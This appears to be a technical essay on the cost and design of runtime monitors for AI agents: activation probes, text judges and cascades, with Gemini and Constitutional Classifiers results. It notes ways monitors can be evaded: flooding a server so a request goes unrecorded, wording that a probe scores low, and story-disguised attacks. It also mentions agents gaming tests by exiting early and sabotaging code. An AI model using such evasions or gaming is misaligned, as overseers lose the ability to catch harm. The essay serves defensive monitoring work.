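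ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, from the team that makes DMI-Lib, measured how much extracting hidden states slows prefill. On one A100 GPU running Qwen3-4B, vLLM lost 20% of its throughput at batch size 1 and 42% at batch size 32. At the 42% loss, the same work takes about 70% longer. DMI-Lib lost 14% at batch size 1 and 2.7% at batch size 32. The test excluded storage overhead for both tools. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, vLLM was saving hidden states at all 37 available positions, so a monitor that needs only one layer should reduce throughput less. DMI-Lib's larger loss at batch size 1 matters for a small firm whose server often runs a single agent.

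### How DMI-Lib avoids the delays

DMI-Lib, developed at the University of Maryland, separates reading an activation from sending it anywhere. The operator adds a hook point to the model's code for each activation to be read. The hook point launches a kernel that copies the activation to another place in GPU memory, and this kernel is part of the CUDA graph, like the model's other kernels. Unlike a PyTorch hook, the hook point calls no Python function while the model runs.

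The GPU writes the copy to a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory whose space it reuses once the CPU has emptied it. Small records in memory show which entries are ready, and the CPU can check them with little overhead. A background CPU thread does this and transfers the activations in batches while the GPU computes the next layers. Other threads match each activation with its request and token positions, then store it in a database. With a 2 GB buffer, the largest batch that fit on an 80 GB GPU running Qwen3-14B fell from 124 requests to 116.

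This works only while the CPU empties the buffer at least as fast as the GPU fills it. A bigger buffer only delays the overflow if the model keeps producing activations faster than the link can carry them. Operators can reduce the volume in advance by switching off hook points, which removes their kernels from the graph. They also choose what happens if the buffer still fills. Under the default policy, DMI-Lib makes the model wait until there is room, so the record is complete but users see delays. Under the best-effort policy, the model keeps running and DMI-Lib stops recording some requests.

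Dropping requests is reasonable for research, but a safety monitor has to be more careful. One of the built-in strategies drops the newest requests first. An attacker who knew this could flood the server with harmless requests and then start a malicious one, hoping it would go unrecorded. The other strategy lets the operator specify which requests to keep, such as those from agents that can run shell commands. Even then, the operator should fall back on a text judge for any unrecorded step, since a missing score is not evidence that the step was harmless.

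### Test results for DMI-Lib

Yu and colleagues ran their main offline test on an H100 GPU with Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. They used 500 requests from each of two collections of chatbot conversations and read seven tensors per layer, or 224 to 280 depending on the model. The overhead was 0.4% to 6.8% for DMI-Lib, 34.0% to 59.8% for PyTorch hooks, and 54.1% to 71.2% for NNsight, a Python library for inspecting models. When the tools read only one hidden state per layer and two other tensors, the overhead was 1.0% to 3.3% for DMI-Lib and 21.4% to 57.2% for NNsight.

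The baseline for these percentages was the Hugging Face library without any extraction. That is a fair way to compare extraction tools, but few operators would use that library to serve a busy agent. The online test used vLLM and is closer to production. Requests arrived at random, at average rates from 1 to 256 a second, and each tool sent every layer's hidden states to the CPU. DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per output token at up to 16 requests a second. For Llama-3.1-8B, that time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. At the average request length in one of the collections, 16 requests a second amounts to about 12,000 tokens, or 3.2 GB of activations, every second. A monitor that reads one layer would send about a thirtieth of that.

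NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM serving engine has a debugging feature that can output internal tensors. With this feature on, Qwen3-4B took 9.3 milliseconds per output token at one request per second, compared with 4.5 milliseconds on plain vLLM. Part of this gap could come from other differences between the two engines rather than from extraction.

DMI-Lib's overhead was much higher when Yu and colleagues deliberately overloaded it. They ran prefill alone, which produces activations fastest, and switched on all 325 hook points, including full attention patterns, whose size grows with the square of the text's length. The overhead was 575% to 726%, depending partly on buffer size, and PyTorch hooks reached 807%. With a small set of hook points, the overhead was 13% to 32%. In a related test, leaving some requests unrecorded cut the overhead from 692% to 56%. A linear probe doesn't need 325 tensors,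 but an operator who starts by recording everything in case it proves useful later could easily face an overhead of several hundred percent.

ProjectDMX's home page for *DMI* describes the software as a research preview. DMI supports three model families on Hugging Face and vLLM, but the low-latency streaming that online monitoring would use is still on its roadmap. For now it mainly delivers activations to a database, so an operator would have to build the connection to a live probe.

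### The dispute over vLLM Hook

vLLM Hook is a plugin from IBM Research that reads or changes the internals of a model running on vLLM. Yu and colleagues included it in their online test and called it unusable. At one request a second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 for plain vLLM, and each later token took five to eight times as long. The cause was what one would expect, since every hook made a blocking copy and the engine couldn't use CUDA graphs.

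IBM's own benchmark suggests that the overhead can be small. In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) timed a prompt-injection detector that uses the attention of selected heads. An 8-billion-parameter model took 1.060 seconds to respond without the detector and 1.072 seconds with it, an increase of about 1%. Asking the same model in a separate call whether the prompt was an attack brought the total to 1.153 seconds.

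Both results can be correct, because Ko and Chen's example runs in a notebook and needs internal data from only some parts of the model, while Yu and colleagues needed every layer's hidden states from a server handling a stream of requests. IBM's project page, *vLLM.hook*, also reports that the plugin's delay doesn't grow with prompt length when it captures only the last token. An agent monitor would fall between the two tests, extracting little data per request but handling many requests at once.

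Yu and colleagues' assessment also applies to an old version of vLLM Hook. In November 2026, *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang et al., 2026) presented a rewrite that captures activations inside CUDA graphs by default. The paper describes the remaining decoding overhead as small but doesn't give a percentage. One of its new examples is a probe for agents that reads the last token before the agent acts and estimates the probability that the next action will follow an instruction planted in a tool result.

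The figures for NNsight have a similar problem. Blum and colleagues found that changing activations at a single layer increased the time between output tokens by 154% with NNsight, compared with 1.2% with OrigaMI. *vLLM-Lens* was 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version in a test by the developers of *vLLM-Lens*, but they say a newer version of NNsight, then in development, is roughly as fast as theirs on a single machine.

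In each of these comparisons, the team that ran the test had built one of the tools. The team chose the workload and knew how to tune its own software, but may have run its rival's with default settings. But the teams agree on the basic mechanism, and two of them independently got overheads of a few percent by working inside the CUDA graph. Operators can rely on these findings more safely than on any ranking of the tools.

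### Models split across several GPUs

A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits doesn't fit on one 80 GB GPU, so engines split it across several. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds some of the layers, and a probe for layer 40 runs on the GPU that holds that layer. In tensor parallelism, every GPU holds a slice of every layer. The GPUs add their partial results together, and in the usual arrangement each then has the complete activation, so a linear probe can read it from any one of them. Queries, keys and the intermediate values of the feed-forward block stay divided, and a monitor that uses them has to combine the slices from the different GPUs.

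DMI-Lib avoids extra communication between GPUs by giving each one its own buffer and background thread. It labels each piece of activation data with its origin so that the operator can join the pieces later. On Qwen3-14B with tensor parallelism, the overhead was 1.7% to 3.3%. Four GPUs were 2.22 times as fast as one with extraction and 2.25 times as fast without it. Blum and colleagues ran their 123-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. vLLM's built-in feature handled several GPUs in one machine from the start, and *vLLM-lens* also supports both kinds of parallelism across machines.

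In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) record the activations of models with up to 70 billion parameters on four GPUs. They calculate that 1,500 tokens across 80 layers take up 1.97 GB for each type of activation. Their abstract reports a speedup of up to 41 times over a method that repeats the forward pass for every layer and runs at only 0.6 tokens a second. That speedup is of little use for estimating overhead without a comparison to the same model running normally. The caption of their throughput table still contains a drafting note to replace dummy values with measured results, so its figure of 21 tokens a second for the 70B model needs confirmation. Their method also records activations for only the newest token at each step, so it would miss most of what an agent reads in a tool result.

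### Long agent sessions and very large models

The requests in these tests were much shorter than an agent's. Prompts in the two collections Yu and colleagues used averaged 211 and 247 tokens. Blum and colleagues mostly used 512 tokens, and up to 16,000 for attention scores on an 8-billion-parameter model. The median agent step in He and colleagues' data had a history of at least 70,000 tokens.

A long agent history may not by itself increase the extraction overhead. As long as the history is in the KV cache, the engine computes activations only for the new tokens, so the monitor has no more to extract at step 50 than at step 5. The monitor does have to store its earlier scores, because the engine won't recompute those activations while the history stays cached. But if the server runs short of memory, it may discard the history of an agent that is waiting for a slow tool. The engine then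 has to process the whole history again at the next step, which produces all of its activations in one burst. A 2 GB buffer holds only about 1,500 tokens' worth of activations from all 80 layers of a 70B model, so a monitor that records every layer would have to pause the model or lose data. The monitor also has to identify tokens it has already scored, or it will count the same suspicious passage twice.

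The tests also leave out very large mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward blocks, so a token takes less arithmetic than in an ordinary model of the same total size, while its activation can be just as long. The GPUs therefore produce more activation data per second of computing, and any fixed overhead from extraction becomes a larger share of the total. The only mixture-of-experts model that Blum and colleagues tested was Mixtral-8x7B, which is much smaller than the trillion-parameter models now in use. Yu and colleagues tested no mixture-of-experts models.

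Some evidence suggests that extraction works at that scale. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model with a modified copy of SGLang, another serving engine. The work required processing tens of thousands of tokens a second, since 3 billion tokens would have taken about a year at 100 a second. But collecting data for research is easier than monitoring live traffic, because no user notices if a batch takes a few seconds longer. Google DeepMind's deployment of probes in Gemini is more encouraging for live monitoring, since the company presumably wouldn't accept a large slowdown in a product with so many users.

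An operator considering a probe can measure the overhead on its own system fairly easily. It can replay a few hundred recorded agent sessions at realistic load, with and without extraction, and compare the time per output token and the number of sessions the server can hold at once. The replay should include the long pauses while tools run, because otherwise the server will rarely discard a history and the test will miss the largest bursts.

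## What probes and text judges cost, alone and combined

Researchers often describe activation probes as nearly free. The claim has four premises:

- The agent runs its forward pass whether or not anyone monitors it.
- The operator can read the activations cheaply.
- The probe needs very little computation of its own.
- The probe detects enough to replace a text judge.

A probe avoids an extra forward pass only if it reads the agent's own activations during the original run, since replaying the transcript later requires another pass. Reading the activations reduces throughput by one or two percent with a good tool and by 40% or more with a badly suited one. The probe itself adds very little computation. It is doubtful that a probe can replace the text judge. Anthropic's production-grade system still uses a language model as a second stage after its probe, and Google DeepMind got its lowest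 error rate from the same arrangement. If the judge is still needed, a probe saves money only by reducing how often the judge runs.

### The million-fold saving

The earlier estimate that a judge needs about a million times as much arithmetic as a probe is easy to check. For each token, a linear probe needs about one multiplication and one addition for each of the activation's 8,192 numbers. A language model needs about the same for each of its parameters, so for a judge with 8 billion parameters the ratio is

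$$\frac{2 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000}{2 \times 8{,}192} \approx 980{,}000$$

This matches the six orders of magnitude that McKenzie and colleagues claim. The ratio is about 120,000 for a judge with 1 billion parameters and 8.5 million for one with 70 billion. They list 16,384 operations for their attention probe, which computes two weighted sums per token. That count should arguably be twice as high, but doubling it makes no difference at these ratios.

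The ratio is correct but not very useful for budgeting, because the agent uses most of the compute. An agent with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. The 8-billion-parameter judge adds 11% to that, and the probe adds about a hundred-thousandth of a percent. So replacing the judge with a probe saves at most the equivalent of 11% of the agent's compute, however small the probe is.

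Extracting activations reduces the probe's compute advantage over the judge and can reverse it. If extraction reduces throughput by 2%, roughly equivalent to 2.8 billion operations per token, the judge uses about six times as much compute as the probe, instead of a million times as much. If extraction reduces throughput by 40%, the probe uses 3.5 times as much compute as the judge. The two use equal compute when the reduction is about 11%. This conversion is rough, since memory speed often limits a GPU more than arithmetic does, but it shows that the extraction tool affects a probe's total compute far more than the probe's design does.

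These counts leave out attention, which matters for agents. McKenzie and colleagues give the full cost of running Llama-3.1-8B over a text of $S$ tokens as

$$1.6 \times 10^{10} \, S + 262{,}144 \, S^2$$

The squared term is the computation used by attention. They drop it because their texts had at most 4,000 tokens, and at that length it adds less than 7%. At 61,000 tokens the two terms are equal. At 100,000 tokens, a plausible length for an agent's transcript, the total is 2.6 times the simple estimate. By their formulas, Gemma-3-12B needs less computation at that length than the smaller Llama model, because most of Gemma's layers attend only to a short window of recent text. An operator choosing a judge for long transcripts should therefore check how its attention works as well as its size.

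### How well the cheap probes did

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They had GPT-4o invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then write user messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They removed ambiguous examples and those in which single words revealed whether the stakes were high. They trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B.

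The team tested the probes on six other, unfamiliar datasets, including medical notes, red-teaming prompts and ToolACE, a synthetic set of conversations with tool use. The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, similar to judges with 8 to 12 billion parameters fine-tuned for the task. Larger judges with only a prompt did better, and the gap was clearer at the low false positive rate discussed earlier.

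Extra training on examples from the target collections improved the probes a great deal. Even 32 examples helped, and with more, the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter judge. But the team didn't train its fine-tuned judges on these examples, so the result doesn't show that a probe would beat a judge given the same extra training.

Some of the probe's mistakes look like reactions to single words. It gave a high score to a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but a low score to the same message without the word "emergency". It also gave too low a score to a request for a Barcelona itinerary followed by instructions for harassing people in the street. A coding agent's transcript contains many alarming words used harmlessly, such as "kill" in a command to stop a process, so a probe with this weakness could raise many false alarms.

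The test also provides little evidence about detecting misconduct, because an agent can behave well in a high-stakes conversation or cheat on a task where nothing important is at stake. McKenzie and colleagues show that a probe can match a medium-sized judge on a property of short texts, using negligible computation. Computing for the whole project, including failed experiments, cost about $7,000.

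### Rereading a growing transcript

So far, the judge has read each token once. But an agent's transcript grows with every step, and an operator who wants to stop a harmful action has to check the transcript before the task is over. Suppose an agent works for 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each. The finished transcript has 100,000 tokens. If the judge reads everything so far after each step, the total is

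$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 2{,}000 \times \frac{50 \times 51}{2} = 2{,}550{,}000$$

tokens, or 25.5 times the length of the transcript. By McKenzie and colleagues' formulas, an 8-billion-parameter judge that works this way does about three times as much computation as the 70-billion-parameter agent it is watching, because the agent's engine caches its history and the judge's engine doesn't.

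Giving the judge a cache too lets it process only the newest 2,000 tokens at each step, which brings the total back down to 100,000 tokens. This technique, called prefix caching, works only if the start of the judge's prompt never changes. The instructions have to come first, then the transcript, then the request for a rating, which the engine can discard after each check. If the prompt opens with the current step number, or drops the oldest messages to save space, the engine has to recompute everything after the change.

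Caching 100,000 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B takes about 13 GB of memory, which the engine has to keep in use while the agent waits for its tools. A firm that rents its judge avoids this memory problem but may have to pay for cached tokens. If they cost a tenth of the normal price, the 2.45 million repeated tokens cost as much as 245,000 new ones, bringing the total to about 3.5 times the price of a single reading.

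The operator can also check less often or show the judge less text. The table shows how many tokens the judge reads for the same 50-step task.

| When the judge reads | Tokens read | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Everything so far, after each step, no cache | 2,550,000 | Cost |
| Everything so far, after each step, with a cache | 100,000 | Memory, and a prompt that can't change |
| Everything so far, after every fifth step, no cache | 550,000 | Up to four steps go unchecked for a while |
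| The last three steps, after every second step | 148,000 | No view of anything older |
| Everything, once the task is over | 100,000 | Too late to stop anything |
| Everything, after one task in ten | 10,000 on average | Nine tasks in ten go unread |

Reviewing finished tasks works well for measuring how often an agent misbehaves, and for banning a user or fixing a prompt afterwards, but it comes too late to stop the agent from sending a harmful email. Random sampling saves the most money, but a judge that reads a tenth of all tasks catches at most a tenth of the harmful ones. A more sensible compromise is to check before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, and review the rest after the task ends.

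*The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) tested a schedule close to the fourth one in the table. The judge was the same model as the agent, Gemma 4 E4B. After every second step, it read the last three steps and wrote at most 80 tokens, which added about 11% to the cost of running the agent. A judge as large as the agent can therefore be affordable if it reads and writes little. This judge was used to detect repetition and drift off the task, which are easier to see in three steps than slow sabotage would be.

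They also trained a probe for the same purpose and reported zero measured overhead. That figure is somewhat doubtful because the probe uses the Hugging Face option for returning hidden states, which added 11% to decode time when Yu and colleagues tested it on another small model. The main support for the zero seems to be that the probe makes no additional model calls. The probe's AUROC of 0.84 is also weak evidence because it was trained on only 35 examples with approximate labels.

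A judge's cost also depends on how much it writes. McKenzie and colleagues' prompted judges wrote nothing, because the team compared the probabilities of two fixed answers. A judge that writes 300 tokens of reasoning after each of 50 steps produces 15,000 tokens, each requiring its own forward pass. If the input is well cached, this output can easily cost more than reading it.

### Whether a more expensive judge is better

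*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as judges. Its 3,010 responses come in pairs, one with misbehavior and one without. The misbehavior falls into three groups: safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in the task. Because operators run judges at scale, the team focused on models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens. At $10 per million, the 15,000 tokens of reasoning in the example above would cost 15 cents per task.

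The judges missed between less than 10% and about 70% of the misbehavior. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash were among those that missed the least, but they raised somewhat more false alarms. Grok-4-Fast and GLM-4.7 had a better balance between the two kinds of error.

Larger judges weren't reliably better. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the 8-billion-parameter version both flagged a large share of harmless responses. The benchmark doesn't plot quality against price, but Kramár and colleagues compared three judges from one family on requests for help with cyberattacks. The cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a weighted error of 3.7%, compared with 2.0% for Flash and 2.2% for Pro, the most expensive.

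Paying for a judge to reason before answering may be a better use of money. The version of Qwen3-4B that does this missed far less misbehavior than the version that answers directly. Asking judges to quote evidence helped them find safety violations but sharply increased false alarms, perhaps because a judge that has to find a suspicious passage can usually find one even when nothing is wrong.

A small fine-tuned judge is a cheap alternative for problems like those it was trained on. After Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on insecure code, its miss rate on similar examples fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But the same judge missed 86% of specification gaming in coding tasks. After training on all their data, the judge still missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training. A small fine-tuned judge therefore suits an operator who knows exactly what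 to look for, and the same is probably true of a probe.

The judges tested were inexpensive models, most of which now have successors, so the best judge an operator can buy today is probably better. The tested judges also answered only yes or no, so an operator could not adjust a threshold to reduce false alarms.

### How a cascade works

A cascade runs a cheap monitor on all traffic and an expensive one on a small part of it. In the version Kramár and colleagues use, the probe's score $s$ has two thresholds:

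$$\text{alarm} = \begin{cases} \text{no} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the judge decides} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{yes} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

The probe clears cases that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the uncertain cases in between to the judge. Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the judge and raises the cost. Other cascades use only the lower threshold, so the probe can clear a case but never raise an alarm by itself.

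Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), give the cost as

$$C = C_{\text{probe}} + f \times C_{\text{judge}}$$

where $f$ is the share of harmless cases that reach the judge. They ignore harmful cases because these are too rare to affect the bill. With a nearly free probe, a cascade that sends 5% of cases to the judge costs about a twentieth as much as judging everything.

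The saving limits how many harmful cases a cascade can catch. Suppose a cascade has only the lower threshold. If the probe sends 90% of harmful cases to the judge and the judge catches 80% of those, the cascade catches 72%. A better judge can't recover the 10% that the probe cleared. An attacker can exploit this by finding wording that the probe scores low, so the judge never reads it.

A cascade can still do better than its judge alone, because a harmless case causes a false alarm only if both monitors flag it, and the two often make different mistakes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw a small improvement on their test data, but warn that it might disappear if someone deliberately attacks the probe.

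A cascade's performance also depends on how the operator chooses the uncertain cases. McKenzie and colleagues sent the judge the cases whose scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two monitors' scores. Their cascade performed as well as a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge while using that judge on only 40% of the cases. But half of their test examples were high-stakes, so the median lay between the high-stakes and low-stakes examples. In real traffic, where perhaps one case in 10,000 is harmful, the median score belongs to an ordinary case. Their rule would send the judge the most typical traffic and leave the highest-scoring cases to the probe alone. Operators can avoid this problem by using fixed score thresholds.

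An operator who can't afford a judge could build the cascade inside the probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe's score. If the score is uncertain, they add terms that multiply pairs of numbers in the activation, then groups of three and so on, until the score is clearly high or low. On average, this uses slightly more parameters than a linear probe and performs about as well as computing every term. But the method averages the activations of all the tokens in a prompt, and Google DeepMind's results suggest that averaging would fail on an agent's long transcripts.

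### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Harmful requests are hard to identify because security professionals ask very similar questions for legitimate reasons. The team trained the probes only on short inputs but also tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly harmless code. In the harmful prompts, the team placed a request for an attack at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code.

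Several standard designs failed on these long prompts. The table shows how often each monitor missed a long attack and how often it flagged a long harmless prompt.

| Monitor | How it reaches one score | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | Averages all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | Takes the peak of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
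| Attention probe | Averages all tokens with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | Adds up the highest token score from each of several heads | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | Takes the highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Reads the prompt and answers | 6.1% | 0.7% |

This is the same trade-off between averages and maximums as in the earlier example of a planted instruction, on a far larger scale. The team selected the rolling attention probe, a compromise between the two, for further tests. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked as well, with 1.3% of attacks missed and 1.2% of harmless prompts flagged, but it made training 22 times as expensive. An operator who trains and tests a probe only on short chats could easily deploy one that misses almost every attack in an agent's long task.

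The team also searched for probe designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that was much like MultiMax with some additional parts and performed about as well as the rolling attention probe.

The team compared monitors using a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. The best result came from a cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. An appendix gives the share as about 3% for the same setting, so the cascade cuts spending on Flash by a factor of roughly 12 to 30. The error bars are wide, and the team cautions against reading much into the monitors'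 ranking.

All the monitors were weak against disguised requests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as part of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. A cascade helps with these attacks only if the probe's score is at least uncertain enough to send them to the next monitor.

The findings informed probes that now run in Gemini products, though Kramár and colleagues don't specify whether the live system includes the judge. They tested probes only on user prompts, not on the model's output, and didn't try to flag a response partway through. An agent, however, does most of its damage through its own tool calls. One of their technical results should still help with agents. They show that an attention probe can update its score for each new token from two stored numbers per head, so it never has to reprocess the transcript, whereas a judge without a cache would.

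### Anthropic's path to a 1% monitor

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models that checked prompts and responses for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They blocked most jailbreaks (attempts to get around the model's safety training). But they increased computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

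Cunningham, Peng and colleagues made an early attempt in 2025 to reduce this cost by reusing the main model's own computation. They tested probes on about 6,500 harmful prompts, some from people who had attacked the earlier classifiers. A probe with a moving average did about as well as a separate classifier that costs between 2% and 9% as much as the main model. Retraining only the main model's last layer did about as well as a classifier that costs 25% as much. Placing either method in front of a full-size classifier cut the total cost more than tenfold with little loss of detection. The researchers withheld the real costs and used illustrative figures, such as 0.1% for the probe. Nobody had attacked the probes directly, so it was unknown how well they would withstand such attacks.

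In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues addressed that gap by having people attack four successive systems and counting the serious weaknesses the attackers found. A weakness counted as serious if the attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Compute relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
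|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Reading the prompt and response together cost more but made the system harder to fool, because attackers had been using code words that made sense only with the prompt. Screening with a small classifier reduced the cost, but that classifier still had to read everything and accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost. Replacing it with a probe removed nearly all of that share.

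This probe reads every layer of the model at once, because using fewer layers made it worse. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Their estimate assumes 46 layers with activations of 4,096 numbers, but McKenzie and colleagues list the same model with 62 layers and 5,376 numbers, which would give about 667,000 operations. On either figure, the probe needs less than a ten-thousandth of the classifier's computation. Extracting the activations could matter more than the probe's computation if they had to leave the GPU.

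In the final system, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a score before the sigmoid function, so positive values point towards harm. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier −3, the result is 0.85, which is still positive. The probe's score gets slightly more than half the weight, even after the more expensive model has read the text. Anthropic had good reason to keep using the probe's score, because the probe's mistakes were more independent of the classifier's than two classifiers' mistakes were of each other.

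Anthropic tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which scored the traffic without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the original system. The cascade without a probe, in the third row of the table, had a lower refusal rate of 0.036%, so adding the probe made the system much cheaper to run but did not reduce refusals.

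Anthropic estimates that the added compute is roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This fits the other figures, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%. The share is probably higher for a smaller model such as Sonnet, because the classifier uses the same compute while the model it protects uses less. Anthropic doesn't break the figure down, so we don't know how much of it, if any, comes from extraction.

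The claim that the final system is also the most robust is less certain than the claim about cost. One weakness in 198,000 queries is a lower rate than two in 226,000, but with such small counts the difference could easily be luck. Still, more than 1,700 hours of attacks revealed no obvious hole from replacing the small classifier with a probe.

### Why a cascade saves less on an agent

An escalation rate of 5.5% sounds as if the classifier would stay idle most of the time. That is true for single exchanges, but an agent's task has many steps, and the probe can escalate at any of them. If it escalated 5.5% of steps at random, the chance that a 50-step task would reach the judge at least once would be

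$$1 - 0.945^{50} \approx 94\%$$

When a step reaches the judge, the judge may have to read the whole history to understand it. In the earlier example, rereading everything at every step took 2.55 million tokens, so doing this for 5.5% of steps would take about 140,000. A judge with a cache can read every step of the task in 100,000 tokens, which is less than the cascade would use.

Keeping the judge's cache between escalations reduces its reading, because it only has to read up to the last escalated step. That is about step 34 on average, or about 68,000 tokens. This saves a third of the reading, far less than the 94.5% one would expect from the escalation rate. The saving on writing is much larger, because the judge writes its reasoning about 2.75 times per task instead of 50. The agent also seldom has to wait for a verdict.

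Real escalations wouldn't be randomly spread across tasks. The probe might trigger at every step of a network security task and never during a spreadsheet task. If so, most tasks would skip the judge, and the saving would be larger. An operator can check this by running the probe on recorded tasks and counting how many it would escalate at least once, because the share of tasks escalated is a better guide to cost than the share of steps. Showing the judge only the last few steps would also cut costs, but it would hide any earlier steps the agent took to prepare an attack.

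### What developers run on their own agents

Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's probes were built to detect users who want help with something dangerous, not agents that cheat on their tasks or sabotage their operators' code. Such an agent may be working for an innocent user, in which case there is no malicious request for the probes to detect.

In their public accounts, developers mostly describe monitoring text to catch agents' own misconduct. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, GPT-4o read a model's reasoning and actions on coding tasks and looked for tricks such as exiting a program early so that the tests would appear to pass. OpenAI's more recent account of its monitoring, described earlier, also suggests that it monitors what a model writes. Goodfire's probes for reward hacking are research rather than part of a developer's monitoring of live agents.

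None of these public cases shows a developer using activations to catch misconduct by its own deployed agents. A developer could be doing so without announcing it, since details of a monitor help people evade it. A company that already extracts activations for one probe can add a second with a few thousand more operations per token, so computation probably isn't the obstacle. It would be harder to find enough examples of real sabotage to train the second probe, and to show that it catches something a text judge would miss.

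## Hosting a separate open-weight model as observer

A firm that rents a closed agent can still use a probe if it hosts a separate open-weight model, the observer, to read the agent's transcript. The firm trains the probe on the observer's activations. The observer doesn't have to write anything, so its serving engine only runs prefill. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of errors in tool calls, collected activations from 18 models in much the same way. It generated the calls first, then ran the finished text through each model again, which was quick because this pass generated no new text.

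A separate observer model needs its own forward pass, which serves only the monitor, whereas probes on the agent can be nearly free because they use a forward pass the agent has to run anyway. The operator therefore pays the full cost of running the observer, including the GPUs, the memory for the KV cache and the hours when the hardware is idle.

### What an observer costs to run

A model's computation per token is roughly proportional to its active parameters, the ones it uses for that token. If the closed agent has 100 billion active parameters, an observer with 8 billion parameters that reads every token once needs 8% as much computation, and one with 27 billion needs 27%. These figures exclude attention, which adds computation for both models in amounts that depend on their architectures.

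Unlike a text judge, which must run every layer to generate its verdict, a probe only requires the layers up to the one it reads. If it reads layer 18 of a 36-layer observer, the engine can stop there, which halves both the computation and the cache.

Memory can be a bigger problem than computation. Qwen3-8B, a plausible small observer, has 36 layers, each with 8 key-value heads whose vectors contain 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 100,000-token trajectory takes

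$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 100{,}000 \times 2 \approx 14.7 \text{ billion bytes}$$

or about 15 GB. The weights take another 16 GB, so an 80 GB GPU has room for about four trajectories of that length.

An operator that checks every step must either keep each trajectory's cache in memory while the agent waits for its tools or have the observer reread the history. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 tasks a day, spread evenly, and each task lasts half an hour and ends at 100,000 tokens. About 21 tasks are running at any moment. Their caches average half their final size, so together they take up about 150 GB, which requires three GPUs. But the computation would keep a single GPU busy for only 2.9 hours a day, assuming that the GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second and that the observer needs as much arithmetic as McKenzie and colleagues' formula gives for Llama-3.1-8B.

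The table shows what the firm would pay under three arrangements. The price of $3 per GPU-hour is an illustrative assumption, and an operator should substitute its own rate.

| Arrangement | GPUs | GPU-hours per day | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read finished tasks in one nightly batch | 1, for part of the night | 2.9 | 0.9 cents |
| Check every step, and move the caches of waiting agents to CPU memory | 1, plus a spare | 48 | 14 cents |
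| Check every step, and keep all caches on the GPUs | 3, plus a spare | 96 | 29 cents |

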